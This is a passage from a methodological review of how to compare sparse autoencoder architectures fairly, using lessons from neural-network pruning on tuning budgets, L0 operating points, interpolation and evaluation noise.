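Longer training closed the gap completely in the first row and mostly in the second. Closing it in the third took about fifty times the original retraining, and the higher rate got no extra epochs in that comparison, so we don't know which rate would do better with unlimited time. Still, most of the higher rate's apparent advantage came from faster convergence. In the 60-and-60 case, Wang and colleagues noticed that accuracy was still climbing when the schedule first cut the learning rate, which effectively stopped the network's training partway through.

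A comparison at a fixed number of epochs can therefore favor whichever method converges faster under the chosen schedule. The schedule's shape also matters, since *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining* reports that a simple linear decrease in the learning rate allows much shorter retraining.

### Random pruning with a good schedule

Le and Hua (2021), in *Network Pruning That Matters*, had already shown that retraining could matter more than the choice of pruning method. They retrained with a cyclic schedule, which raises the learning rate to a high value over the first few epochs and then lowers it along a cosine curve. With this schedule, a ResNet-50 pruned by L1 norm reached 75.26% accuracy after losing about 17% of its parameters. The reported accuracy for GAL, which learns what to remove through adversarial training, was 71.95% at nearly the same size.

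They then replaced the importance scores of several published methods with random numbers. One of these methods was Taylor pruning, which estimates how much each filter contributes to the network's performance.

| Parameters removed | Taylor pruning, as published | Random pruning, cyclic schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 44.5% | 74.50% | 74.91% |
| 30.1% | 75.48% | 75.54% |
| 11.4% | 76.43% | 75.93% |

Importance scores may still be useful. Random pruning had the better schedule, and it removed the same number of filters from each layer as Taylor pruning did. Only the choice of filters within each layer was random, so it still relied on Taylor pruning to determine which layers could lose the most filters. Le and Hua also ran each ImageNet experiment in this comparison only once or a few times, and all three gaps are at most half a point. But if a better schedule can make up for choosing filters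 at random, then comparing results from two papers with different schedules can't show which method chose better filters.

The recipes are also hard to recover afterwards. Le and Hua give Taylor pruning's original learning rate as 0.001, but Wang and colleagues list it as 0.01.

### Magnitude pruning after thousands of runs

Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, did the extra work of tuning every method themselves. They compared magnitude pruning with two more complex techniques. Variational dropout learns how much noise each weight can tolerate and removes the weights that tolerate the most. L0 regularisation penalises the number of nonzero weights during training. Gale and colleagues set no limit on tuning and ran more than 4,000 experiments on translation with a Transformer and image classification with ResNet-50.

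The complex methods performed inconsistently. On the Transformer, they beat magnitude pruning at low to moderate sparsity but did worse than it at high sparsity. On ResNet-50, variational dropout equalled or beat magnitude pruning, but L0 regularisation failed to produce a network that was both sparse and accurate, despite hundreds of attempts.

Gale and colleagues next improved the magnitude-pruning recipe for ResNet-50. They left the first layer unpruned, pruned the last layer less, and trained 1.5 times as long. With 80% of its weights removed, the network reached 76.52% accuracy, 0.17 points below the unpruned network. This was better than an earlier method that used reinforcement learning to decide what to prune. Magnitude pruning now beat variational dropout at all but the highest sparsity.

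That last result favours the baseline, since variational dropout did not get the longer training. This is reasonable if we compare computation, because variational dropout used 312 accelerator-hours (9.75 hours on 32 accelerators) and magnitude pruning used 100 (12.5 hours on 8). With the longer schedule, magnitude pruning would still use about half as much as variational dropout. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether we hold training steps or computation equal.

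### One recipe for all, or the best recipe for each

Le and Hua mainly recommend comparing pruning methods under the same retraining configuration, and Wang and colleagues agree. If everything else is identical, only the method can explain a difference. But a configuration can suit one method and hurt another. For instance, Gale and colleagues set the starting value for variational dropout's noise level to −10 for the Transformer. On ResNet-50 the same value gave poor accuracy, −20 gave good accuracy but no sparsity, and −15 worked. Anyone who had insisted on the Transformer's value would have reported that variational dropout fails on image classifiers. Le and Hua's own cyclic schedule did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when they retrained ResNet-34 on ImageNet for only a few epochs.

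The alternative, which Le and Hua also accept, is to tune each method to its best. This avoids handicapping a method with unsuitable settings, but it brings back the original problem if one method gets more tuning effort. It can also credit a method with gains from a better schedule that would have helped the other method just as much. Wang and colleagues point out that such comparisons can be endless, since researchers can always look for a better schedule for the losing method.

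They propose a practical check, which is to swap the recipes. With two methods and two recipes there are four combinations, and a paper that gives each method its own recipe reports only two of them. Suppose the FVU values at an L0 of 40 are as follows:

| | Older method's recipe | Newer method's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 22.0% | 20.4% |
| Newer method | 21.6% | 20.0% |

The paper would report an improvement from 22.0% to 20.0%, but the newer method is only 0.4 points better under either recipe, and the other 1.6 points come from the recipe. If the newer method had scored 22.5% with the older recipe, the better method would depend on the recipe. Wang and colleagues would then give more weight to the recipe that produces better results, and the newer method is still ahead under that one. Readers need all four numbers to tell how much of the gain comes from the method.

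### How the number of trials changes the score

Tuning usually means training with several settings and keeping the best result. The best of many trials tends to be better than the best of a few, even if the methods are equally good. If scores across settings follow a normal distribution, the expected best of $n$ independent trials lies $c_n$ standard deviations from the mean, where

$$c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

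and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

| Trials | Expected distance of the best score from the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Suppose FVU varies across settings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A team that runs 20 trials of its own method and 3 of an equally good baseline can expect its method to lead by about 0.5 points, as much as some published improvements. Each of the 23 trials is equally likely to be the best, so the team's method appears better 87% of the time (20 in 23).

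In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best score for every number of trials up to the number run. They tested this on a task that sorts film reviews into five levels of sentiment, trying 50 random hyperparameter settings each for logistic regression and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected best accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, and the neural network did with more. A paper that gave only the two best scores would hide that the ranking depends on the number of trials.

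The curve needs no additional training, because it comes from the trials that tuning has already produced. However, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original formula is biased and makes methods look worse than they are. It treats the observed trials as if one could draw the same trial twice. Their unbiased version averages over sets of different trials. If we order $B$ scores from worst to best as $v_{(1)}, \dots, v_{(B)}$, the expected best of $n$ is

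$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{j=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, v_{(j)}$$

For example, four trials with FVUs of 30%, 28%, 25% and 21% form six pairs. The best score is 21% in three of them, 25% in two and 28% in one, for an average of 23.5%. The original formula also counts pairs that repeat a trial, which raises the average to 24.1%.

The bias can change which model ranks first. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations with 25 trials, the original formula on average ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order when estimating the best score from 20 to 25 trials. In simulations with 50 trials, they also found that 95% confidence intervals computed with the bootstrap, a common method, contained the true value only about 70% of the time by $n = 20$. Both formulas assume independent random settings, so they don't apply to tuning by hand, where each choice depends on earlier results.

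Giving each method the same number of trials isn't automatically fair either. Dodge and colleagues note that methods have different settings to search, that a trial of one may take far more compute than a trial of another, and that years of experience may have narrowed the search ranges for a familiar method. Their rule for unequal budgets is that if the method with less tuning wins, the result stands, because more tuning would only help it, but if the other method wins, the cause could be the method or the tuning.

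### The settings of a sparse dictionary

The same mistakes are easy to make with dictionaries, most obviously in setting the learning rate. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs at 0.00005, while *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) used 0.0005, ten times as much. Both rates may be right, since the second paper also used batches about eight times as large, and larger batches often tolerate higher rates. But a rate copied from one set-up to another still needs to be tuned there.

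Training length varies almost as widely. *Multilingual Steering by Design* used about 123 million tokens per SAE, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) about 410 million, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) a billion. Karvonen and colleagues scored TopK and ReLU SAEs at intervals up to 500 million tokens and found that most of the improvement on many metrics came in the first 50 million, with slow gains after that. They caution that small numerical gains may still matter, especially for wide dictionaries. If two methods differ by half a point of FVU, slow improvement late in training could reverse their order.

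The sparsity penalty needs a coefficient and often a warm-up period, during which the penalty rises gradually from zero. A full penalty at the start can switch latents off before they have learned anything useful. Gale and colleagues describe the same problem in variational dropout, where large parts of a network can become noise early in training, and they also tried raising the penalty gradually. *Multilingual Steering by Design* warmed up its penalty over the first 5% of training. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial activations with known features, warmed up the penalty over the first third of training for its L1 baseline and used no warm-up for JumpReLU.

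JumpReLU has further settings, including an initial threshold and a bandwidth. The threshold is a hard step, which gives training no direct gradient for moving it, so the method approximates one from activations close to the threshold. The bandwidth determines how close they must be. *Multilingual Steering by Design* set both to 0.001, and *SynthSAEBench* set both to 1. *SynthSAEBench* started from SAEBench's procedure and changed these settings to suit its artificial data, after which JumpReLU performed well and had few dead latents. A benchmark that kept the original values for consistency might have unfairly ranked JumpReLU lower.

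Dead latents weaken a baseline without changing its nominal width. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the share of live latents for JumpReLU baselines at an L0 of about 20, and in three sets of results it was 89%, 72% and 51%. A rival of the same nominal width with few dead latents would have nearly twice as many working directions as the 51% baseline. The paper's new method also starts from an already trained SAE, so it gets extra training. To isolate the method's effect, the original SAE should continue training for the same number of additional tokens.

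The usual remedy for dead latents is the auxiliary loss. It has a coefficient, often 1/32 or 1/30, and a threshold for how long a latent must go without activating to count as dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* set this threshold at 256,000 examples for its TopK SAEs, the hierarchical SAE paper used about a million tokens, and others use ten million. The choice considerably changes how many latents are reported as dead. For example, if a healthy but rare latent activates on one token in a million, independently each time, its chance of counting as dead is 77% with a threshold of 256,000 tokens, 37% with a million and less than 0.01% with ten million.

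### How much a tuned ReLU or JumpReLU baseline would recover

The ReLU SAE is the natural counterpart of L1-norm pruning, an old and simple method that nearly every new one claims to beat. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs with the recipe from the Anthropic interpretability team's April 2024 update. The ReLU SAE had the lowest loss recovered of the seven architectures they tested, which they note agrees with Anthropic's August 2024 update and with the papers that introduced Gated and TopK SAEs. Between L0 100 and 500, most of the other architectures came to perform about equally well, but ReLU still did worse.

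That is fairly good evidence that ReLU is worse at reconstruction, since several teams found it independently. It is also expected, because the L1 penalty causes shrinkage even at the exact minimum of the loss, so longer training or a better learning rate can't remove it. L1-norm pruning was different, since its poor results came largely from unfinished training. The size of ReLU's disadvantage is less certain, because none of these comparisons shows how far the gap would narrow if ReLU had the same number of trials as its rivals, each with its own learning rate, warm-up and remedy for dead latents.

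JumpReLU's ranking is much less settled. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* chose it because earlier work had found it a "slight Pareto improvement" over Gated and TopK SAEs. In SAEBench, however, BatchTopK and TopK recovered more loss than JumpReLU at L0 below 100. *Sparse but Wrong* compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK on the same layer of the same model, Gemma-2-2B, but trained for longer and used different measures. The two behaved alike at low L0, but at high L0 JumpReLU was much better at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can detect a given concept. These studies differ in metrics as well as training recipes, so tuning is only one possible explanation for the disagreement. Still, a "slight" advantage under one recipe is a weak reason to choose an architecture under another.

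*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training recipes matter. It measured how much removing individual latents damages a model's predictions. In comparisons across different models, removing TopK latents had seemed to do more damage than removing JumpReLU ones. Among publicly shared SAEs of equal width on a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, the order reversed, though the difference was small. Two JumpReLU SAEs trained with different recipes differed far more clearly, with median damage of 0.51 and 2.06 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. The paper suggests that the length of the decoder directions is a likely cause, because removing a latent with a longer direction disturbs the activation more. A result attributed to "JumpReLU" may therefore belong to one particular way of training it, although the experiment didn't measure reconstruction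 and so doesn't show that one recipe gives a lower FVU.

### What to report about tuning

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing and found that 74% gave at least some of their best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. The best settings allow someone to repeat a result, but readers need the ranges and number of trials for every method to judge whether the baseline had a fair chance. If the best learning rate lies at the edge of its range, the search should extend past that edge. Gale and colleagues did something similar even for random pruning, which they included only as a lower bound. Initial tests suggested that it worked best when pruning ended early, so they added earlier end points to its search.

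The rule for selecting the winner must also be explicit. Choosing the lowest FVU from trials with different L0 would favour the densest dictionary, so trials should be compared at the same sparsity. *SynthSAEBench* does this by using a controller to adjust the penalty during training until the SAE reaches a target L0. Selection should use different text from the final evaluation, or the winning score will be partly due to luck.

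*Multilingual Steering by Design* reports about three hours on one H100 GPU for each SAE. At that rate, 20 trials for each of two methods at four operating points would take 480 GPU-hours. A team without that much compute can run fewer trials, as long as both methods get the same number and the paper states it.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) is a good example of how to report dead latents. It defines a dead latent as one that was not selected on any of the last ten million activations, and gives the count for every run at each checkpoint where any run had one. The highest count was 3 out of 16,384. It also states the auxiliary coefficient, learning rate and batch size, and notes that it keeps the learning rate constant, whereas the software library it follows would lower it.

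Evidence of convergence would have exposed the weak pruning baselines soonest. A plot of FVU against training tokens for each method shows whether either was still improving when training stopped or when the schedule cut the learning rate. A flat end to the curve isn't conclusive, because a very low learning rate also flattens it. A stronger test is to retrain the baseline at one operating point with twice the tokens, stretching the schedule to match. If its FVU falls by as much as the new method's claimed advantage, the baseline's original training run was too short.

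## Choosing the operating points

Even after researchers tune both methods comparably, the result can depend on the sparsity levels they choose to measure, because a method that wins at one level may lose at another.

### Curves that cross

Few pruning papers measured enough points to show how a method behaves across compression ratios. Blalock and colleagues looked at the four most common combinations of dataset and architecture outside MNIST and found that most papers used three points or fewer for each trade-off curve, and often just one. Peer-reviewed papers did no better. Even papers that tested the same network on the same dataset often had no compression ratio in common.

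A comparison needs more than one operating point because the better method can change with the compression ratio. Blalock and colleagues showed this using their own implementations of several simple pruning methods. One of them, Global Gradient pruning, works like global magnitude pruning but first multiplies each weight by its gradient, which gives a rough estimate of how much the network's loss depends on that weight. On CIFAR-VGG, a classifier for small photographs, Global Gradient was more accurate below about tenfold compression and Global Magnitude was more accurate above it. Testing only at a ratio of 4 would therefore have favored Global Gradient, while testing only at 16 would have favored Global Magnitude, and each result would have been correct at its own ratio. The ranking also varied by network, with Global Gradient consistently beating layerwise magnitude pruning on CIFAR-VGG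 but consistently losing to it on ResNet-56.

Blalock and colleagues therefore recommend at least five operating points and suggest compression ratios of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each ratio is double the one before, so the points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. On CIFAR-VGG, three of these points would fall below the crossing and two above it.

Curves for sparse dictionaries can also cross. When Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK, they compared it with JumpReLU on the language model Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of about 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better at all three, but it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at 16. On the same layer of the same model, SAEBench found that BatchTopK did less damage, by a similar measure, at L0 up to about 100. The two studies used different training recipes, and SAEBench's main results are for dictionaries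 four times as wide, so a crossing found in one set-up may not carry over to another.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* has only two points per curve, at L0 80 and 160, which is too few to show whether fidelity is levelling off. The paper also plots target L0 instead of measured L0, which matters because its JumpReLU SAEs aren't guaranteed to hit their targets.

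### Hitting a target L0

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on every token, so its L0 is normally exactly $k$. At high $k$, L0 can be lower because fewer than $k$ latents may be positive, and ReLU sets the others to zero. *AdaptiveK* reports that the L0 of its TopK SAEs matched $k$ from 20 to 320 but often fell short at 640.

Methods with a sparsity penalty have no such control. At a given $\lambda$, the number of active latents depends on how much each one improves the reconstruction. That varies between models, as the penalties that Bussmann and colleagues used for their JumpReLU SAEs show:

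| Target L0 | Penalty on GPT-2 small | Penalty on Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

Doubling L0 required dividing the penalty by about 2.2 on GPT-2, but by four or five on Gemma. In a small artificial model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that a tenfold increase in an L1 penalty reduced L0 only from 14.7 to 7.9. At a fixed penalty, L0 varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.6. In *Sparse but Wrong*, which also used artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs kept nearly the same L0 over a wide range of penalties.

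Researchers therefore usually train with many penalty values and keep the SAEs closest to their targets, but the match can be poor. Bussmann and colleagues criticise the paper that introduced JumpReLU for directly comparing SAEs with significantly different L0. A controller that adjusts the penalty during training, like the one in *SynthSAEBench*, avoids most of this problem.

BatchTopK meets its target exactly in training, where it selects latents over a whole batch, but not necessarily afterwards. Batch selection makes a latent's activity on one token depend on the other tokens in the batch, which *MetaSAEs* (2026) found unsuitable for collecting reproducible statistics about individual tokens. After training, a fixed threshold replaces batch selection and removes this dependence, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Bussmann and colleagues estimate the threshold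 by averaging the smallest positive latent value from each of several batches, which does not guarantee that $k$ latents will be active on new text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), BatchTopK SAEs trained with $k = 20$ had a measured L0 between 19.4 and 22.9, depending on their width. The highest value is almost 15% above the target. In the invented example from the beginning, the older method's FVU falls from 30% at L0 20 to 22% at L0 40. On that curve, raising L0 from 20 to 22.9 would lower FVU by about 1.8 points, which is more than many published improvements.

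A fixed threshold can also produce different sparsity on different text. *TopK-Guided* (2026) studies a related technique that speeds up language models by skipping small activations. A threshold set to skip 50% of them skipped 48.14% on one dataset and 48.36% on another. L0 should therefore be measured on the same text as the fidelity score.

One remedy is to choose the threshold so that the expected L0 equals $k$, as *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov et al., 2025) does. In the same paper, such a threshold lowered the explained variance of an ordinary TopK SAE at L0 64 from 85.77% to 85.11%. Researchers should therefore score each SAE with the activation rule that people will use in practice, and report which rule they used.

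### Comparing at equal L0

If the baseline is a TopK SAE, it is simplest to retrain it with $k$ set to the new method's measured L0. Otherwise, researchers can estimate the baseline's FVU at that L0 from two measured points, one below it and one above it. Suppose the baseline is the older method from the invented example, with an FVU of 22% at L0 40 and 16% at L0 80, and a new penalty-based method has an FVU of 20.5% at L0 50. The new method's FVU is 1.5 points lower than that of the nearest baseline point, but it also uses ten more latents per token.

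To correct for this, we draw a straight line between the two baseline points on logarithmic axes and read off its value at L0 50. With $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the baseline's two L0 values and $F_1$ and $F_2$ for its FVU at each, the estimate at $L$ is

$$F = F_1\left(\frac{F_2}{F_1}\right)^{t}, \qquad t = \frac{\ln(L/L_1)}{\ln(L_2/L_1)}$$

Here $t = \ln(50/40)/\ln(80/40) = 0.32$, so 50 lies about a third of the way from 40 to 80 on a logarithmic scale. The estimate is $22 \times (16/22)^{0.32}$, or 19.9%. At equal L0, the new method is therefore 0.6 points worse than the baseline. Determining whether this difference is more than noise requires repeated runs and a statistical test.

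On ordinary axes, a straight line between the same two points gives exactly 20.5% at L0 50, which would make the methods look equal. FVU usually falls more slowly as L0 increases, so that line lies above the true curve and makes the baseline look worse than it is.

We can check the interpolation by hiding a measured point and predicting it from its neighbours. For the older method, the points at L0 20 and 80 predict 21.9% at L0 40 on logarithmic axes, close to the measured 22%, but 25.3% on ordinary axes. If the logarithmic prediction also missed by more than the claimed improvement, the baseline would need more points.

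The smaller the claimed gain, the more closely L0 has to match. On a curve like this one, a 5% mismatch in L0 changes an FVU of 20% by about 0.4 percentage points, so a claimed gain of half a point needs an almost exact match. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compares TopK with an L1 penalty at only roughly equal L0, between about 9 and 13, but it finds that TopK's reconstruction error is about ten times lower. The L1 SAEs' error changed by less than a factor of two over their whole range of L0, so the mismatch can't explain the gap.

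### Going beyond the measured range

Interpolation works because measurements on both sides limit the estimate's error, a limit that extrapolation lacks. In the invented example, the newer method's FVU fell from 20% at L0 40 to 15% at L0 80. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes predicts 11.25% at L0 160, which would beat the older method's 12%. The measured value was 13%, so relying on the extrapolation would have meant ranking the methods in the wrong order. If the two methods' measured ranges don't overlap, comparing them requires training more dictionaries.

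Changing $k$ in a trained SAE saves training runs, but the results can differ from what the method achieves when trained with the new $k$. When Balagansky and colleagues lowered $k$ in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with $k = 128$, many more latents became nearly dead, activating on fewer than one token in 100,000. Raising $k$ worked better for BatchTopK, whose reconstructions kept improving up to an L0 of about 512. The researchers suggest that this is because BatchTopK already uses different numbers of latents on different tokens during training.

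The HierarchicalTopK loss is designed to give a whole curve of reconstruction error against sparsity from one training run. It averages the reconstruction error over every number of active latents up to 128, so the SAE learns to work at all of them. On Gemma-2-2B, this single SAE matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at 32, 64 and 128 active latents.

### Fitting a formula to the curve

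Some researchers would prefer to summarise a whole curve with one or two numbers. A forum post, *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, proposes fitting a Hill curve, a formula common in biology. It relates sparsity to the "performance hit", which is one minus loss recovered, with mean ablation as the reference. With $s = 1/\mathrm{L0}$ for sparsity and $h$ for the performance hit, a Hill curve can be written as

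$$h = \frac{s^n}{K^n + s^n}$$

The formula predicts a hit that approaches zero when very many latents are active and one when almost none are, as it should. In the simplest form, $n = 1$, only $K$ has to be fitted, so even four points are enough. A higher $K$ is better because the model tolerates more sparsity for the same hit.

But the simplest form, with $n = 1$ for both methods, can't represent crossing curves, because the method with the higher $K$ is then better at every L0. Letting $n$ vary allows a crossing, but then neither parameter alone shows which method is better. The post reports that Gated SAEs had a scale parameter five to six times the baseline's and an exponent about 1.3 times smaller. Someone choosing an SAE at L0 50 would still have to put both parameters into the formula.

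$K$ is also hard to interpret, because it is the sparsity at which half the performance is lost. If an SAE with an L0 of 50 has a performance hit of 2% and $n = 1$, then $K$ is 0.98, meaning that half the performance is lost at an L0 of about 1. Nobody would use an SAE that sparse, so $K$ is an extrapolation.

The post considers two alternatives, a straight line and a power law, but reports that it is difficult to tell which formula suits the data from MLP and attention layers. Some results from quickly trained transcoders looked more like quadratics. Commenters preferred to put both axes on logarithmic scales, which needs no formula. A fit can be a useful summary, but a paper should also print the measured L0 and FVU of every dictionary so that readers can interpolate for themselves.

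### The SAEBench grid

SAEBench has the most systematic grid so far. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven architectures at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), with target L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. This gave 18 dictionaries per architecture for each of two language models. They trained every dictionary on the same data in the same order. The L0 targets double at each step, like the compression ratios that Blalock and colleagues suggest, though the penalty-based SAEs didn't always reach them.

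On Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, most architectures differed clearly in loss recovered only below an L0 of 100. The order from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal (a ReLU SAE whose penalty gradually changes from L1 towards counting active latents) and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, only P-anneal and ReLU clearly lagged. A paper that tested only at an L0 of 320 could reasonably conclude that BatchTopK and Gated SAEs are equivalent, even though they differ clearly at 20.

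Part of this convergence may come from the metric. Loss recovered can't exceed 100% by much, so differences shrink as every method gets close to it. If two SAEs recover 97% and 98% at low L0, and 99.4% and 99.6% at high L0, the gap falls from 1 percentage point to 0.2. Yet the second SAE leaves a third less loss unrecovered in both cases. Plotting the unrecovered loss on a logarithmic axis would show whether the relative advantage also shrinks.

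Averaging scores over a range of L0 doesn't replace comparing architectures at the same L0. One of SAEBench's charts averages each architecture's scores between L0 40 and 200 to show the effect of width. In their online summary, Karvonen and colleagues warn against using this chart to compare architectures, because each has a different distribution of L0 values in that range. An architecture whose SAEs had L0 values nearer 200 would have an advantage on loss recovered.

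### Which range matters

Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing new methods at L0 between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents. No single value was best for every task in their benchmark. Lower L0 often made latents easier for people to understand, while higher L0 improved reconstruction. An L0 of 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that much of this range is too low. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained BatchTopK SAEs on them at different L0 values. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. The SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features that tend to occur together into the same latents. The SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

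The mixing happens because it improves the reconstruction. When too few latents can be active, some of the features present have no active latent of their own. Another latent can partly make up for a missing feature by including a little of it, if the two features often occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the SAE trained at L0 5 with one they built from the correct features and limited to the same L0. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. The correct dictionary would therefore rank lower on a trade-off curve measured below the true L0.

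Nobody knows the true L0 in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how similar the SAE's decoder directions are to one another, since latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a sparse probing benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

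The estimate is rough. On one Gemma layer the similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. The artificial data is also built on the assumption that activations are sums of separate features, which may be only partly true of language models. But the probing results don't depend on that assumption, and they point to a similar value. Architectures differ most in reconstruction error below an L0 of 100, where a lower error may come from mixing features, so a lead that exists only there is weak evidence of a better dictionary.

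A grid of L0 values at 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 would cover both the usual range and the region around 200. With artificial data, the true L0 is known, so researchers can place the grid around it. *SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs at L0 from 15 to 45 on data with a true L0 of 34.

Researchers should fix the range of operating points before they see the results, and *AdaptiveK* shows why. Its SAE uses more latents on complex texts than on simple ones. *AdaptiveK* reports beating all its rivals at equal sparsity, but acknowledges that some match or exceed it when they use more than ten times as many active latents. It discounts those cases, arguing that they "violate the sparsity-fidelity tradeoff", since an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct anything.

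That argument doesn't support the exclusion, because it concerns width and every SAE in the comparison has 16,384 latents. A rival SAE with a higher L0 and a lower error also doesn't violate the trade-off, because it is another point on the curve. A better reason to leave such points out is that *AdaptiveK*'s SAE for Gemma-2-2B activates 214 latents on average, and someone who wants a short list of latents to read has no use for an SAE that activates over 2,000. But then the claim should be limited to the range of L0 in which the SAEs were compared.

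That range may be narrow. The variants for which *AdaptiveK* lists averages on Gemma-2-2B activate between 144 and 415 latents, so they provide no evidence about L0 below 100. The paper also gives two values of explained variance, 74.3% and 80%, for what appears to be the same default setting. This 5.7-point difference is larger than the 4.6-point gain it reports when the average rises from 214 to 415 latents, so readers can't reliably place even the default SAE on the curve.

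## Measuring the noise

Training the same method twice gives two different scores, so a small gap between two methods may be luck. Readers of pruning papers had almost no way to tell. When Blalock and colleagues plotted the published results for the four most common combinations of dataset and architecture outside MNIST, only one result had a standard deviation. Changes in accuracy were often well below one percentage point, so nobody could say which differences between methods were real.

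Noise can also be large. Blalock and colleagues ran Global Gradient pruning on CIFAR-VGG with several random seeds, and at 16-fold compression two of them gave accuracies of 0.88 and 0.61. The method ranks weights using a single batch of images, which differed between seeds. A team that ran it once could have published either number. Accuracy collapses close to this compression ratio, so a standard deviation measured at a lower ratio would not have predicted the variation here. Noise therefore needs to be measured at the operating points where the claim is made. Blalock and colleagues recommend reporting means and sample standard deviations whenever feasible.

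### What to repeat

A dictionary's score depends on chance in three ways. The evaluation seed determines, for example, which latents or texts a benchmark samples. The training seed sets the dictionary's initial weights and often the order of the training data. Scores also fluctuate between checkpoints, the copies saved during training, so the final score depends partly on when training stopped. This effect is called checkpoint jitter.

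| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| This finished dictionary scores higher than that one | The evaluation, with new evaluation seeds |
| This method produces better dictionaries | The training, with new training seeds |
| The result doesn't depend on exactly when training stopped | The evaluation, at several late checkpoints |
| This latent is more than an accident of one run | The training, followed by a search for the same latent |

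Most papers on new methods make the second claim, and repeating the evaluation can't support it. If a lucky start produced an unusually good dictionary, that dictionary will score well with every evaluation seed. Several checkpoints from one run don't help either, because they share the same start. Training seeds also take the longest to repeat. In Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench, training one SAE took between 3 and 12 hours on an H100 GPU, while most evaluations took less than 40 minutes.

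### Scoring one dictionary five times

Chanin scored one public SAE five times on six benchmarks, changing only the evaluation seed. It was a JumpReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Because the SAE stayed the same, all the variation in its scores was evaluation noise. The last column below gives the minimum reliable difference, the smallest gap between two single scores that noise alone would rarely produce.

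| Benchmark | What it tests | Mean score | Standard deviation | Noise as a share of the score | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | Whether five latents can detect a concept (113 datasets) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | Whether editing one fact about something leaves other facts alone | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | Whether a written description predicts when a latent activates | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
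| Sparse probing, 1 latent | Whether one latent can detect a concept (5 datasets) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | Whether deleting latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | Whether deleting one class's latents spares other classes | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.04 |

TPP has about the same standard deviation as sparse probing, but its noise is high as a percentage because its score is close to zero. The minimum reliable difference is therefore larger than the score, so a rival SAE would need to score more than twice as high for a single comparison to be reliable. SCR and TPP also did badly when Chanin checked them against artificial data with known features.

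Using more datasets appears to greatly reduce the noise. With one latent, sae-probes had a standard deviation of about 0.001, compared with 0.009 for ordinary sparse probing. If the noise on each dataset is independent, averaging over 113 datasets instead of 5 should reduce it by a factor of $\sqrt{113/5}$, or about 4.8. The rest of the reduction may come from sae-probes using cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise large weights in its classifiers.

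Part of the noise in autointerp comes from sampling, because it normally describes and tests 1,000 random latents. When Chanin used the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002. On three other public SAEs, fixing the latents reduced the noise less or not at all.

The overall pattern was similar on those SAEs, from Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, but individual figures could be very different. Noise in SCR with 500 latents was 6% of the score on the main SAE, 3% on the Llama SAE and 27% on the GPT-2 SAE. Chanin therefore recommends treating the published thresholds as a rule of thumb and recomputing them when a comparison is close.

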